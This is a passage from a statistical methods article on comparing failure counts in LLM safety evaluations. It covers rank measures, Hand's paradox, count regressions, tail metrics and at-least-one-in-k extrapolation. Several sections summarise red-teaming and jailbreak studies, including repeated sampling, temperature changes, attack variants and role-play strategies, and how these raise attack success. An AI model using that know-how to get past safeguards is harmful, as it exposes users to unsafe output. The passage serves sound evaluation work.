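Brunner gives an example with three six-sided dice in which each die tends to beat the next and the last tends to beat the first, each with an A of 0.57. The dice sometimes tie, but Brunner points out that the win ratio and the win odds can produce the same kind of cycle, so changing how ties count doesn't solve the problem.

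A circle is impossible if the distributions are stochastically ordered, meaning that for any two conditions, one has at least as large a share of units above every cutoff. The fitted distributions for Qwen and Gemma are ordered this way, with Qwen higher throughout. P and Q are not, because more of Q's prompts have at least one failure, but only P has a prompt with more than six. Long-tailed distributions can easily cross like this when one model has many small risks and another has a few severe ones.

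One solution is to compare every condition with the same reference distribution. Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues (2016), in *Rank-Based Procedures in Factorial Designs*, use a version that Brunner and Puri proposed in 2001, in which the reference is an equal mixture of all the conditions. The result for a condition is the average of its A values against every condition, including an A of 0.5 against itself. For K, that is

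(0.5 + 5/9 + 4/9) / 3 = 0.5

L and M also get 0.5, so the circle becomes a three-way tie.

The mixture has to give each condition equal weight, however many units it has. An older method weights conditions by sample size, which can mislead. Brunner and colleagues illustrate this with three normal distributions with means of 1, 0 and −1. If the samples have 20, 10 and 5 units, the middle distribution gets 0.388 and appears to have low values. If they have 5, 10 and 20 units, it gets 0.612 and appears to have high values, although none of the distributions has changed. With equal weights, it gets 0.5 both times.

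The reference method always gives a consistent order, but even with equal weights, that order can change when a team adds or removes a model. If a team compares only K and L, K gets 0.528 and L gets 0.472, so K looks worse. If the team adds M and a fourth model with the same counts as M, K gets 0.486 and L gets 0.514, so L looks worse, even though the counts for K and L haven't changed.

The usual labels don't apply to these averages either, because each condition is part of its own reference. With three conditions, the highest possible value is 0.83, even if all of one model's counts are higher than the other two models' counts.

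### When most prompts get worse

Vargha-Delaney A can also point in the opposite direction from the change in failures on most individual prompts. Suppose a developer updates a model and tests both versions on the same five prompts.

| Prompt | Failures before | Failures after | Percentile before | Percentile after | Change in percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 30 | 50 | +20 |
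| 3 | 3 | 4 | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 70 | 90 | +20 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | −90 |

Four of the five prompts fail more often after the update. But in the 25 pairs of an old count with a new one, the new count is higher in 10, lower in 11 and equal in 4. A for the new version against the old one is (10 + ½ × 4)/25, or 0.48, which suggests a slight improvement.

This is Hand's paradox, which David Hand described in 1992. The percentile columns show how it arises. A count's percentile is the share of old counts below it, plus half the share equal to it. The four prompts that got worse each moved up 20 points, and the one that improved moved down 90. The average change is −2 points, so A is 50 − 2 = 48%.

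Fay and colleagues showed in 2018 that this relationship holds in general. As *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) explains, their result gives A a causal meaning, "the expected change in quantile going from control to treatment". A quantile is a percentile on a scale from 0 to 1, and A equals 0.5 plus the average change in quantile. A therefore averages the effects on individual prompts, measured in ranks, so one prompt that drops from the highest rank to the lowest can outweigh several that each move up one place.

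In the example, total failures fell from 15 to 14, so A correctly indicates that the new version is slightly better overall. It would be wrong only if used to judge whether most prompts got better or worse.

### Comparing each prompt with itself

To answer that question, an analyst can compare each prompt only with itself. The same-prompt version of A is

Same-prompt A = share of prompts with more failures in the first condition + ½ × share with equal counts

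For the five prompts above, with the new version as the first condition, it is 0.8.

*On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* (Greenland, Fay and colleagues, 2020) discusses this distinction because a widely downloaded article had confused the two versions. That article compared a diet drug with a placebo. It found that a random patient on the drug had a 48.6% chance of weighing more than a random patient on the placebo, and interpreted this as the proportion of patients who get worse on the drug. But the average difference was one pound, and if the drug had made every patient exactly one pound lighter, nobody would have got worse.

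Greenland and colleagues also give an example in which higher values are worse. Without the treatment, a third of patients would have an outcome of 2, a third 4 and a third 6. With it, a third would have 1, a third 3 and a third 5. Comparing treatment with no treatment gives A = 1/3. The share of patients harmed depends on which treated and untreated outcomes belong to the same patient.

| How the outcomes belong together | Share harmed |
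|---|---|
| Everyone improves by one: 2 becomes 1, 4 becomes 3, 6 becomes 5 | 0 |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 1/3 |
| Two get slightly worse and one improves greatly: 2 becomes 3, 4 becomes 5, 6 becomes 1 | 2/3 |

A trial that gives each patient only one treatment can't distinguish between these cases. Even with normal distributions and equal variances, Hand's paradox is possible whenever A lies between 0.17 and 0.83. An A of 0.8, well above the cutoff for a large effect, therefore doesn't prove that most individuals would have a higher value in the first condition. The two versions must have the same direction if the treatment changes everyone's outcome by the same amount, but *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* calls that a strong assumption.

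It is easier to observe both outcomes for a prompt than for a patient. Greenland and colleagues say that researchers could observe both for one patient if the treatment's effects wore off completely and nothing else changed over time. An evaluator can usually get much closer to these conditions with prompts by starting a fresh conversation for every response. Red-teamers can't start afresh because they learn as they go. If separate groups attack the two models, the evaluator can calculate only the ordinary A.

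*Randomized Empirical Processes by Algebraic Groups, and Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses* gives a reason to prefer the ordinary A even for some paired data. In a study that treats a patient's two eyes differently, the within-person version of A compares one eye with the other. Outside the study, both eyes would normally get the same treatment, so the patient would never face the situation being compared. This objection doesn't apply to prompts, because a company that switches models sends the same prompts to the new model.

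Broadwater and Broadwater gave both models the same prompts, so a same-prompt A exists for AIR-Bench. Based on the totals, it lies between 0.586 and 0.636, depending on how many prompts both models failed on and which model failed more often on those. The whole range is above 0.5, so Hand's paradox doesn't occur here. Qwen failed more often on 22% to 27% of the prompts, Gemma failed more often on at most 5%, and the two had equal counts on the rest.

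These shares are easier to interpret than the same-prompt A. Greenland and colleagues warn that if ties counted as half, the measure would no longer be the proportion of patients harmed. A treatment with no effect on anyone would score 0.5, and one that helped half the patients and harmed nobody would score 0.25. Likewise, an AIR-Bench value near 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of prompts were worse under Qwen.

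The same-prompt version also depends on the number of responses per prompt. With only one, it equals the ordinary A, since both are 0.5 plus half the difference in failure rates. The shares of prompts on which each model does worse can then also be due entirely to chance. If two models both had a 50% chance of failing on every prompt, about a quarter of the prompts would fail only under the first model and another quarter only under the second. An evaluator who wants to know how many prompts got worse needs enough responses to each one to distinguish a change in failure probability from chance.

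## Which measures keep the largest failure counts in view?

Lowering the failure count of P's worst prompt from 88 to 8 leaves Vargha-Delaney A unchanged, but it cuts P's total from 100 failures to 20. The simplest effect size that changes with the total is the rate ratio, the mean failure rate in one condition divided by that in the other. P fails in 10% of its responses and Q in 4%, so the rate ratio for P over Q is 2.5. With 8 in place of 88, it would be 0.5. In the 150-response AIR-Bench run, Qwen's rate of 7.54% divided by Gemma's 0.63% gives 12.0. (All effect sizes for P, Q, AIR-Bench and the invented examples in this section are the author's calculations.)

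The rate difference is one rate minus the other. It is 6 percentage points for P and Q and 6.9 for Qwen and Gemma, so the differences are close although the ratios are far apart. The difference gives the number of failures a switch would prevent, while the ratio gives the proportion that would remain. Falls from 3% to 1% and from 0.03% to 0.01% both cut failures to a third, but the first prevents 20,000 failures per million responses and the second prevents 200.

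Both measures count every failure equally, whichever prompt it comes from. The largest counts therefore fully affect the result, but a ratio of 2.5 doesn't show that one prompt produced 88 of P's 100 failures.

### Models for counts

Analysts often estimate a rate ratio with a regression model, which can also adjust for other differences between the conditions. Poisson regression is the basic model for counts:

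log(expected count) = a + b × condition + log(exposure)

Here the condition is 1 for P and 0 for Q, and e^b is the rate ratio. The last term adjusts for differences in the number of attempts per unit. When all units have the same number of attempts and the model has no other variables, e^b equals the ratio of the two means, 2.5.

The Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. P's counts have a mean of 10 and a variance of 754. The negative binomial model replaces that assumption with

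Variance = μ + μ²/θ

where μ is the mean and a smaller θ means more spread. For P over Q it also gives a ratio of 2.5. The choice between the models mainly affects how certain the ratio appears to be, although with unequal exposures or extra variables the estimates can differ too.

Counts can vary far more than a Poisson model assumes. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compared how many tokens (short pieces of text) language models used to edit code under different kinds of feedback. The dispersion ratio, which is about 1 when a model's variance assumption holds, reached 519 for the Poisson model in the main experiment and stayed between 0.6 and 2.1 for the negative binomial. For the same reason, *Artificial Impressions* (2025) chose the negative binomial for counts of hedging words in chatbot answers.

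Sometimes the Poisson model is good enough. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analysed 128 monthly counts of AI incidents. Although 57% of the months had none, no month had more than four, and the variance was only about 1.2 times what the Poisson model implies. The negative binomial model fitted hardly any better.

The negative binomial sets no upper limit on a count, which is a flaw when failures are counted out of a fixed number of responses. With the mean and variance of Qwen's fitted AIR-Bench counts, it would give about 1% of prompts more than 150 failures in 150 responses. The usual version also assumes the same θ for both conditions, but the fitted counts imply about 0.14 for Qwen and 0.017 for Gemma. The beta-binomial model keeps counts within the limit of 150. The negative binomial is better suited to failures found by red-teamers who can make as many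 attempts as they like.

An analyst can also make a model fit by excluding the counts it fits poorly. *Leader-driven or Leaderless* (2025), a study of engagement in online hate communities, brought its dispersion ratios below 2 by excluding outliers, which made up at most 1% of the observations in each model. Its conclusions were the same with the outliers included. Doing this with Gemma would be a serious mistake, because the worst 1% of prompts produce about two thirds of all failures under its fitted distribution.

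### When one condition has no failures

The rate ratio is undefined when the condition in the denominator has no failures, and a Poisson regression then has no finite estimate of b. Some analysts add a small constant to both counts, but the ratio then depends on which constant they choose. If one model fails 100 times in 1,000 responses and another never does, adding 0.5 to each count gives a ratio of 201 and adding 1 gives 101. The rate difference is 10 percentage points and needs no added constant.

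Logistic regression, which models a yes-or-no outcome such as whether a response is a failure, has the same problem. *Lumen-bench* (2026) compared neutral and ethical prompts for models that operate software tools, using a regression that gave each model its own baseline. The regression could not include the three of 30 models that produced no harmful outcomes. Among the remaining 27, the odds of a violation were 11.47 times as high with the neutral prompt as with the ethical one. This figure therefore omits the models with the best safety records.

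### A logistic model of red-teaming instructions

The experiment on red-teaming instructions by Feffer and colleagues shows how such a model works in practice. After some responses failed for technical reasons, 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks remained. An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 10, and scores of 6 or more counted as successes. Feffer and colleagues then fitted a generalized linear mixed model, here a logistic regression with two kinds of terms:

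log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + instruction properties + target model + type of harm + source text

The odds, p/(1 − p), are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The instruction properties are fixed effects, each with its own coefficient. The last three terms are random effects. For example, the model treats the five target models as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread.

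The next table compares the unadjusted success rates. The author calculated the ratios from them, so they are not the mixed model's adjusted estimates.

| Instructions compared | Success rates | Rate ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With examples or without | 21.7%, 14.4% | 1.51 | 1.65 |
| With a definition of harm or without | 15.1%, 18.7% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Long or medium length | 19.2%, 14.9% | 1.29 | 1.36 |
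| Broadest or intermediate description of the risk | 18.3%, 16.1% | 1.14 | 1.17 |

In one comparison, long instructions had a higher raw success rate than short ones (19.2% against 18.0%), but short instructions did better after adjustment in the mixed model. The two groups came from different mixtures of source texts, and some of those texts contained examples, which were associated with more successes. A raw rate ratio also reflects such differences in source texts.

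The test statistics poorly reflect the size of the effects. Instruction length had by far the largest statistic, 150.9 compared with 11.3 for examples, but examples made the larger difference to the raw success rate. The data contained much less independent information about examples because their presence varied only between the five source texts, while length varied across all 45 sets of instructions. When a stronger model wrote the attacks, the same test for examples gave a p-value of 0.083.

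Feffer and colleagues also used the random effects to compare how much the instructions and the target influenced success. A change of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 1.31 for the target model and by 1.24 for the type of harm, so they concluded that the type of harm mattered nearly as much as the target. This conclusion applies to five open models with similar success rates. When they added a leading commercial model as a sixth target, the standard deviation for target models rose from 0.27 to 1.74, which multiplies the odds by about 5.7 (author's calculation).

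The mixed model has no term for individual prompts. It estimates average differences between kinds of instructions and can't show whether a few prompts in each set produced most of the successes.

### An odds ratio for one prompt and for all prompts

If each prompt receives many responses, a mixed model can give every prompt its own random effect. The resulting odds ratio compares two conditions for a given prompt, and it can be much larger than the odds ratio for the whole population. Suppose 90% of prompts are low-risk and 10% are high-risk, and model V has three times model T's odds of failure on every prompt.

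| | Low-risk prompts | High-risk prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of T | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Failure rate of V | 2.9% | 75% | 10.1% |
| Odds ratio | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Rate ratio | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The odds of failure triple on each prompt, but overall failures rise by only about 70%. High-risk prompts contribute most of the failures, and tripling their odds can't triple their failure rates because those rates are capped at 100%. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of overall failures widens as the prompts differ more in risk.

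Both numbers are correct. Someone who plans to send one particular prompt may want the 3.0, while a provider who wants to know how many more harmful responses its users will see needs the 1.7. A reader who mistakes the 3.0 for a ratio of totals would greatly overestimate the extra harm. In the instructions study, the random effects were small with the original five targets, so the two kinds of odds ratio would differ by only a few percent (author's calculation). They could differ greatly with AIR-Bench prompts, most of which never produced a failure while some nearly always did.

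The prompt-level model also assumes that switching models multiplies the odds by the same factor for every prompt. No single factor could turn Q's counts, which run from 2 to 6, into P's, which run from 0 to 88.

### How many prompts fail, and how often

Splitting the rate ratio into two factors shows the uneven spread of failures across prompts, which the single ratio hides. A condition's failure rate is the share of prompts that failed at least once multiplied by the failure rate among those prompts, so the rate ratio is the ratio of the two conditions' shares multiplied by the ratio of their failure rates among those prompts.

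| | Qwen | Gemma | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one failure in 150 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 5.4 |
| Failure rate among those prompts | 27.6% | 12.4% | 2.2 |
| Overall failure rate | 7.54% | 0.63% | 12.0 |

Qwen failed on 5.4 times as many prompts, and 2.2 times as often on prompts where each model failed at least once. P failed on only 0.6 times as many prompts as Q, but 4.2 times as often on prompts where each failed at least once, and the product is 2.5. In the StrongREJECT experiment, the ratio of 10.5 without the safety instructions splits into 9.5 for the number of prompts with a failure and 1.1 for how often failures occurred on those prompts.

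The split depends on how many responses the evaluator collects. With one response per prompt, every failing prompt has a failure rate of 100%, so the whole difference comes from the number of failing prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater's totals for their two runs show how the split changes with more responses.

| Responses per prompt | Rate ratio | Ratio of shares that failed | Ratio of rates among failing prompts |
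|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 2.2 |

The first row uses the overall rates from the longer run. The rate ratio itself hardly changes, which is its great advantage over A in these data.

A hurdle model makes the same split within a regression. The first part is a logistic regression for whether a prompt has any failures. The second part models the number of failures among prompts with at least one, using a distribution that excludes zero. Each part has its own coefficient for the condition, so the conditions can differ in how often prompts have any failures but not in how many those prompts have, or the reverse. Software usually reports the first part as an odds ratio, which is 7.0 for AIR-Bench, not 5.4.

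A zero-inflated model is similar to a hurdle model, but it treats the zeros as a mixture of prompts that can never produce a failure and prompts that could have produced one but didn't. A hurdle model puts the 4,140 prompts with no failures from Qwen in a single group, while a zero-inflated model would estimate how many of them can never produce a failure.

That estimate is suspect. Of the prompts on which Qwen had no failures in five responses, Qwen failed on 790 in the longer run. No realistic number of responses can distinguish a failure probability of zero from one in a million, so the estimate depends on the shape of the distribution the analyst assumes for the other prompts.

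A simple zero-inflated model would also fit badly. If 1,554 prompts could fail, all at the same 27.6% rate, about 1,250 of them would have failed at least once in the five-response run, but only 771 did. Failure rates differ greatly among the prompts that can fail, so the second part of the model needs something like a beta-binomial distribution. A large share of zeros does not by itself require a zero-inflated model, as the monthly incident counts showed.

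### Quantiles and the worst prompts

An analyst can also compare two conditions at a chosen percentile. The 90th percentile is the count that 90% of prompts do not exceed, and the difference between two models' 90th percentiles shows how far apart they are among fairly bad prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports seven percentiles, from the 10th to the 99th, for 700 harmful prompts, along with the share of responses above a harm threshold. Its percentiles describe how harmful a classifier judged the responses to be, not how often each prompt fails.

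Percentiles are reliable only when there are many units. P's two highest counts are 5 and 88, and common rules for calculating percentiles put its 90th percentile at 5, 13.3, 46.5 or 79.7. Q's 90th percentile is 6, so the difference between P and Q could be −1 or more than 70, depending on the rule.

Two other measures include every unit beyond a cutoff. One is the mean of the worst units, such as the average failure rate of the worst 10% of prompts. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses a version of it, called tail value-at-risk, for toxicity scores. The other is the share of all failures that the worst units produce. The table gives both for AIR-Bench, with failure rates out of 150 responses.

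| Measure | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all prompts | 7.5% | 0.63% |
| Median | 0% | 0% |
| 90th percentile | about 26% | 0% |
| 99th percentile | about 97% | about 21% |
| Mean of the worst 10% | about 64% | 6.3% |
| Mean of the worst 1% | about 99% | about 42% |
| Share of failures from the worst 10% | about 84% | 100% |
| Share of failures from the worst 1% | about 13% | about 67% |

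The approximate values come from the fitted Beta distributions and the others from the reported totals. The gap between the models shrinks toward the tail because Gemma has far fewer prompts with many failures than Qwen, but still has some. Qwen's mean is 12 times Gemma's over all prompts, 10 times over the worst 10%, and only 2.3 times over the worst 1%.

The share of failures from the worst prompts is easy to misread because it is higher for Gemma, the safer model. The worst 1% of prompts can't produce more than 1% of the responses, so if 7.54% of all responses are failures, those prompts can account for at most 13.3% of the failures. Qwen is close to that limit because its worst prompts fail almost every time. Gemma's share is 67% because it has so few other failures. The share helps in deciding whether fixing a handful of prompts would solve most of the problem, but using it to measure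 harm would wrongly rank Gemma as worse than Qwen.

The mean of the worst units is safer for that purpose. The worst tenth of P and of Q is one prompt each, so this mean is 88 for P and 6 for Q. If P's worst count fell to 8, its mean would also fall to 8. However, the measure ignores the other 90% of prompts, so a model could improve on all of them without changing it.

### At least one failure in k responses

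All these measures describe harm spread over many responses. If an attacker needs only one success, the at-least-one-in-k rate is more relevant. Estimates of this rate based on each prompt's observed share of failures tend to be too low, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows.

For k up to N, the number of responses collected, a better formula exists. Feng and colleagues attribute it to earlier work on code generation:

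1 − C(N − x, k) / C(N, k)

Here x is the prompt's failure count. The formula gives the share of all possible sets of k responses, chosen from the N, that contain at least one failure. The next table compares the two methods for P and Q.

| k | P, observed proportions | Q, observed proportions | P, sets of responses | Q, sets of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
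| 50 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

With either method, model P looks worse at k = 1, the two models are about equal at k = 4, and model Q looks much worse at k = 50. At k = 100, the second method reproduces the observed share of prompts that failed for each model, while the first method underestimates it for both.

Real comparisons can reverse in the same way. Feng and colleagues found that one of two attack methods was less successful when given a single attempt but more successful when given 15. An evaluator therefore has to base k on the number of attempts a realistic attacker would make, or report the whole curve.

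### Predicting beyond the collected responses

Collecting thousands of responses per prompt is expensive, so evaluators want to predict the rate for a k larger than N. In mathematics and programming, where one correct answer is enough, researchers call the same quantity pass@k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to predict it for up to 1,000 attempts, using data from 1 to 100 attempts per problem.

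*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that counts out of N responses determine the averages of p, p² and so on across prompts only up to p^N, while the at-least-one-in-k rate depends on averages up to p^k. When k is larger than N, the counts therefore don't fully determine that rate, even with an unlimited number of prompts.

For example, suppose each prompt gets one response and 10% of the responses are failures. If a tenth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, the rate of at least one failure in two responses is 10%. If every prompt fails a tenth of the time, it is 19%. One response per prompt cannot distinguish these cases, and by k = 100 the possible rates range from 10% to almost 100%. A beta-binomial model gives a single answer within that range because its curve supplies the missing averages, so the prediction depends partly on the choice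 of curve.

Feng and colleagues make that choice explicit. If R_N is the observed at-least-one-in-N rate and α is the Beta parameter that governs probabilities near zero, their best-performing version predicts

R_k ≈ 1 − (1 − R_N) × (N/k)^α

On AIR-Bench, sampling 1,500 responses per prompt instead of 150 would raise the share of prompts with at least one failure from 27% to about 35% for Qwen, and from 5.1% to about 7.5% for Gemma.

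The formula's average error at 1,000 attempts was 1.7 percentage points, though the paper's introduction gives 1.25, and some errors were larger. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the average error only slightly, to 2.1 points. The remaining errors were more often underestimates, which are the dangerous kind of error in a safety evaluation.

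The same equation can be solved for the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. In three tests with a target of 95%, Feng and colleagues predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Their equation implies that risk grows slowly with more attempts when α is small, although they describe a small α as a sign of rapid growth. With Qwen's α of about 0.05, finding failures in half of the AIR-Bench prompts would take roughly 270,000 responses per prompt, and a small error in α would change that number by tens of thousands.

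All of these predictions eventually approach 100%, because a Beta distribution gives every prompt some chance of failing. Feng and colleagues extend the model so that a share π of prompts can never fail, and the curve levels off at 1 − π. As with zero-inflated models, the observed zeros alone can't determine π.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes using importance sampling to measure small probabilities more directly. This method draws responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weights each response to correct for how much more likely the altered model was to produce it. It can estimate the probability of a rare failure with far fewer responses than sampling from the original model would need.

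### Can a fitted tail be trusted?

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, is another way to predict beyond the data. It uses only the highest values and describes how quickly they become rarer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used one such method on samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect, was 1.67, compared with 2.37 for a log-normal curve. With 1,000 queries instead of 100, the extreme-value method's error fell from about 2.0 to 1.3, while the log-normal curve's error barely improved (author's averages).

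Zhou tested a more ambitious use of the theory, comparing the shapes of two models' tails. The shape parameter ξ is positive for a heavy tail, zero for one that falls off exponentially, and negative for one with an upper limit. Four open models each completed 30,000 text fragments, and a classifier gave every completion a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Before the full runs, Zhou fixed the conditions for claiming that two models differ in ξ. The models' means and their averages over the worst tenth had to be practically equal, the sample had to be large enough, the curve had to fit the data, and ξ had to be stable when the cutoff for "extreme" moved.

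Three apparent findings failed these conditions:

- In a pilot with 2,000 fragments, adding noise to one model seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 fragments the difference was 0.009.
- The models appeared to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. The cause was that many toxic completions had scores crowded just below 1. After a transformation that removes the limit, ξ was close to zero or slightly negative.
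- One pair of models differed by 0.14 with the cutoff at the 97th percentile, but the result disappeared at the neighbouring cutoffs.

No pair met all the conditions. This is weak evidence that tail shapes never differ, because only one of the six pairs had averages similar enough to qualify. That pair differed by 0.095, just below Zhou's minimum of 0.10, and the test would have detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. The case for caution is much stronger, because each of the three false findings looked publishable on its own.

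This caution applies even more strongly to failure counts. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.20 in ξ takes at least 393 values above the cutoff in each condition. The top 5% of AIR-Bench prompts contains only 285 prompts, and many of Qwen's failure counts on them would be at or just below the limit of 150. The mean of the worst 10% can be computed without fitting a tail, and Zhou also prefers it when ξ adds no further information.

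### Success across variants of an attack

An attack method usually has settings, such as the template it uses or the number of rounds it runs, and a published success rate often refers to the best setting alone. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting two more numbers. The variant sensitivity measure is

(best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

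It is 0 if all tested variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one variant succeeds.

Maple and colleagues tested 36 variants of one method on 100 prompts. The choice of summary strongly affects how two of the target models compare (the author calculated the ratios).

| Summary over 36 variants | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ratio |
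|---|---|---|---|
| Best variant | 81% | 17% | 4.8 |
| Mean of all variants | 15.9% | 2.7% | 5.9 |
| Union coverage | 100% | 43% | 2.3 |

One objection is that the best variant shows what an attacker can do. They reply that an attacker can try several variants, which may succeed on different prompts. Llama's 43%, compared with its best single result of 17%, supports their reply.

Both new measures depend on which variants the evaluator includes. Six of the 36 variants share the setting that worked best on Mistral. The sensitivity measure for Mistral falls from 0.80 to 0.19 when calculated over those six alone (author's calculation), because most of the other thirty hardly ever worked. An evaluator can therefore raise the measure by adding variants that hardly ever work.

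Union coverage is also an at-least-one-in-k rate, with variants in place of repeated responses, so it rises with the number of tries even if the variants don't specialise in different prompts. In another experiment, three variants succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the prompts for Mistral, and at least one succeeded on 88%. That is less than the 93% or so expected if success had been unrelated from one variant to the next (author's calculation), though Maple and colleagues take the 88% as evidence that the variants complement each other. Running the best variant three times would show how much of the increase comes from extra attempts rather than variety.

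## What must match before two sets of counts can be compared?

Comparing union coverage over three attack variants with the success rate of a single variant confuses a better attack with extra attempts. No choice of effect size prevents this, because the formulas for d, A and the rate ratio give an answer for any two sets of counts, including counts of different things. (Effect sizes for AIR-Bench and for invented examples in this section are the author's calculations.)

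Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence: the two estimands must be worth comparing. The second is measurement validity: each reported rate must accurately measure its estimand. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

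### 392 responses against one

Their main example of incoherent estimands comes from a paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method had a success rate of 0.89 and the older one had 0.31.

The new method varied the settings for how the model picks its words. It collected eight responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. The older method refined the prompt over 500 steps, then collected a single response. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the rate at which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 is the success rate for a single response.

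If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 independent responses will include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. If 89% of prompts produce at least one harmful answer in 392 responses each, the average rate for a single response could be anywhere from 0.23%, if each of those prompts produced one harmful answer, to 89%, if they produced one every time (author's calculation).

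The rate ratio for 0.89 and 0.31 is 2.9, the odds ratio is 18 and A is 0.79. None of these separates the effect of the method from the effect of 391 extra responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count the older method as successful if any of 392 versions of the prompt from its 500 steps succeeded.

The AIR-Bench totals show how much a mismatch can matter. The table gives the share of prompts that failed at least once for Qwen, divided by the same share for Gemma.

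| | Gemma, 5 responses | Gemma, 150 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 5 responses | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen, 150 responses | 18.5 | 5.4 |

The models and prompts are the same in all four cells. Only the 9.2 and the 5.4 compare like with like.

An evaluator who has the failure count for each prompt can reduce the larger number of attempts to match the smaller. Published success rates alone aren't enough to do this, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often don't explain how they combined attempts.

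### The same average with a different spread

Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable, and Chouldechova and colleagues designed their 49-response experiment to test this. For the 13B model, settings that made responses more random raised the at-least-one-in-49 rate, but the single-response rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures.

Suppose that under a cautious setting, 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. Under a more random setting, the 20 succeed 80% of the time and the 80 succeed 5% of the time. A single response succeeds 20% of the time on average under both settings, but the share of prompts that succeed at least once in 49 responses rises from 20% to about 94%.

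The result was less clear for the smaller 7B model. Its single-response rate also rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings probably had some effect of their own.

Repeated attempts can also make a simple attack look as effective as a sophisticated one. In a survey of 17 jailbreak methods, each method got about 50 attempts per prompt, but the unaltered prompts got only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the survey's 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The survey had reported 31% for single responses to these prompts and 88% for its best jailbreak. Most of that 57-point gap could be due to the number of attempts. The five-point gap between 83% and 88% is not reliable because the two figures come from different judges.

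### Prompts that aren't harmful

Both conditions can also fail because of the prompts. Some of the 160 prompts in that survey are requests for things that no reasonable policy forbids, such as tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time and found that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two.

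This matters especially for long-tailed counts, because a harmless prompt that every model answers will have one of the highest failure counts. If P's worst prompt, with 88 failures, turned out to be harmless, the evaluator would have to drop it for both models, and the rate ratio for P over Q would fall from 2.5 to about a third. So it is worth reading the prompts with the highest counts before calculating anything.

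Comparing failure rates between topics is harder still. A model may fail more often on prompts about adult content than on prompts about crime because the adult-content prompts are easier to answer, and evaluators have no standard way to match prompts on difficulty. The comparison makes sense if both sets are representative samples of the prompts users send, because it then shows how often each kind of failure occurs in use.

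### Red-teamers who make different numbers of attempts

To match the number of attempts by human red-teamers, evaluators have to decide what counts as an attempt. The 20 participants studied by Kim and colleagues made 82 attempts, which ranged from 1 to 26 exchanges with the chatbot. Their 52 successes amount to 63 per 100 attempts, about 9 per 100 exchanges, or 3.5 per hour of red teaming (author's calculations). A safeguard that makes people hold longer conversations before they succeed could reduce successes per hour without reducing successes per attempt, so it would look useless if successes were counted only per attempt.

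The number of successes can also overstate the number of separate weaknesses, because someone who finds one strategy that works can repeat it and get a high count and a high success rate. One participant used the same role-play strategy in five of eight attempts, changing only the character that the chatbot was to play.

Dividing by attempts, or adding their logarithm to a count regression as an offset, assumes that twice as many attempts produce twice as many successes. This assumption is doubtful if people learn from their first success, as Kim and colleagues saw them do. An offset for time similarly assumes that twice as many minutes produce twice as many successes.

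A more serious problem is that the number of attempts can depend on the results. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of success per attempt from 20% to 10%, and every red-teamer stops after their first success. The table gives the expected results.

| Measure | No safeguard | Safeguard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes per person | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Attempts per person | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Average of individual success rates | 40% | 26% | 1.6 |
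| All successes divided by all attempts | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |

Everyone stops at one success, so the counts show no effect, and A calculated from them would be 0.5. The average of individual rates is too high in both groups because one person in five without the safeguard, and one in ten with it, succeeds on the first attempt and gets a personal rate of 100%.

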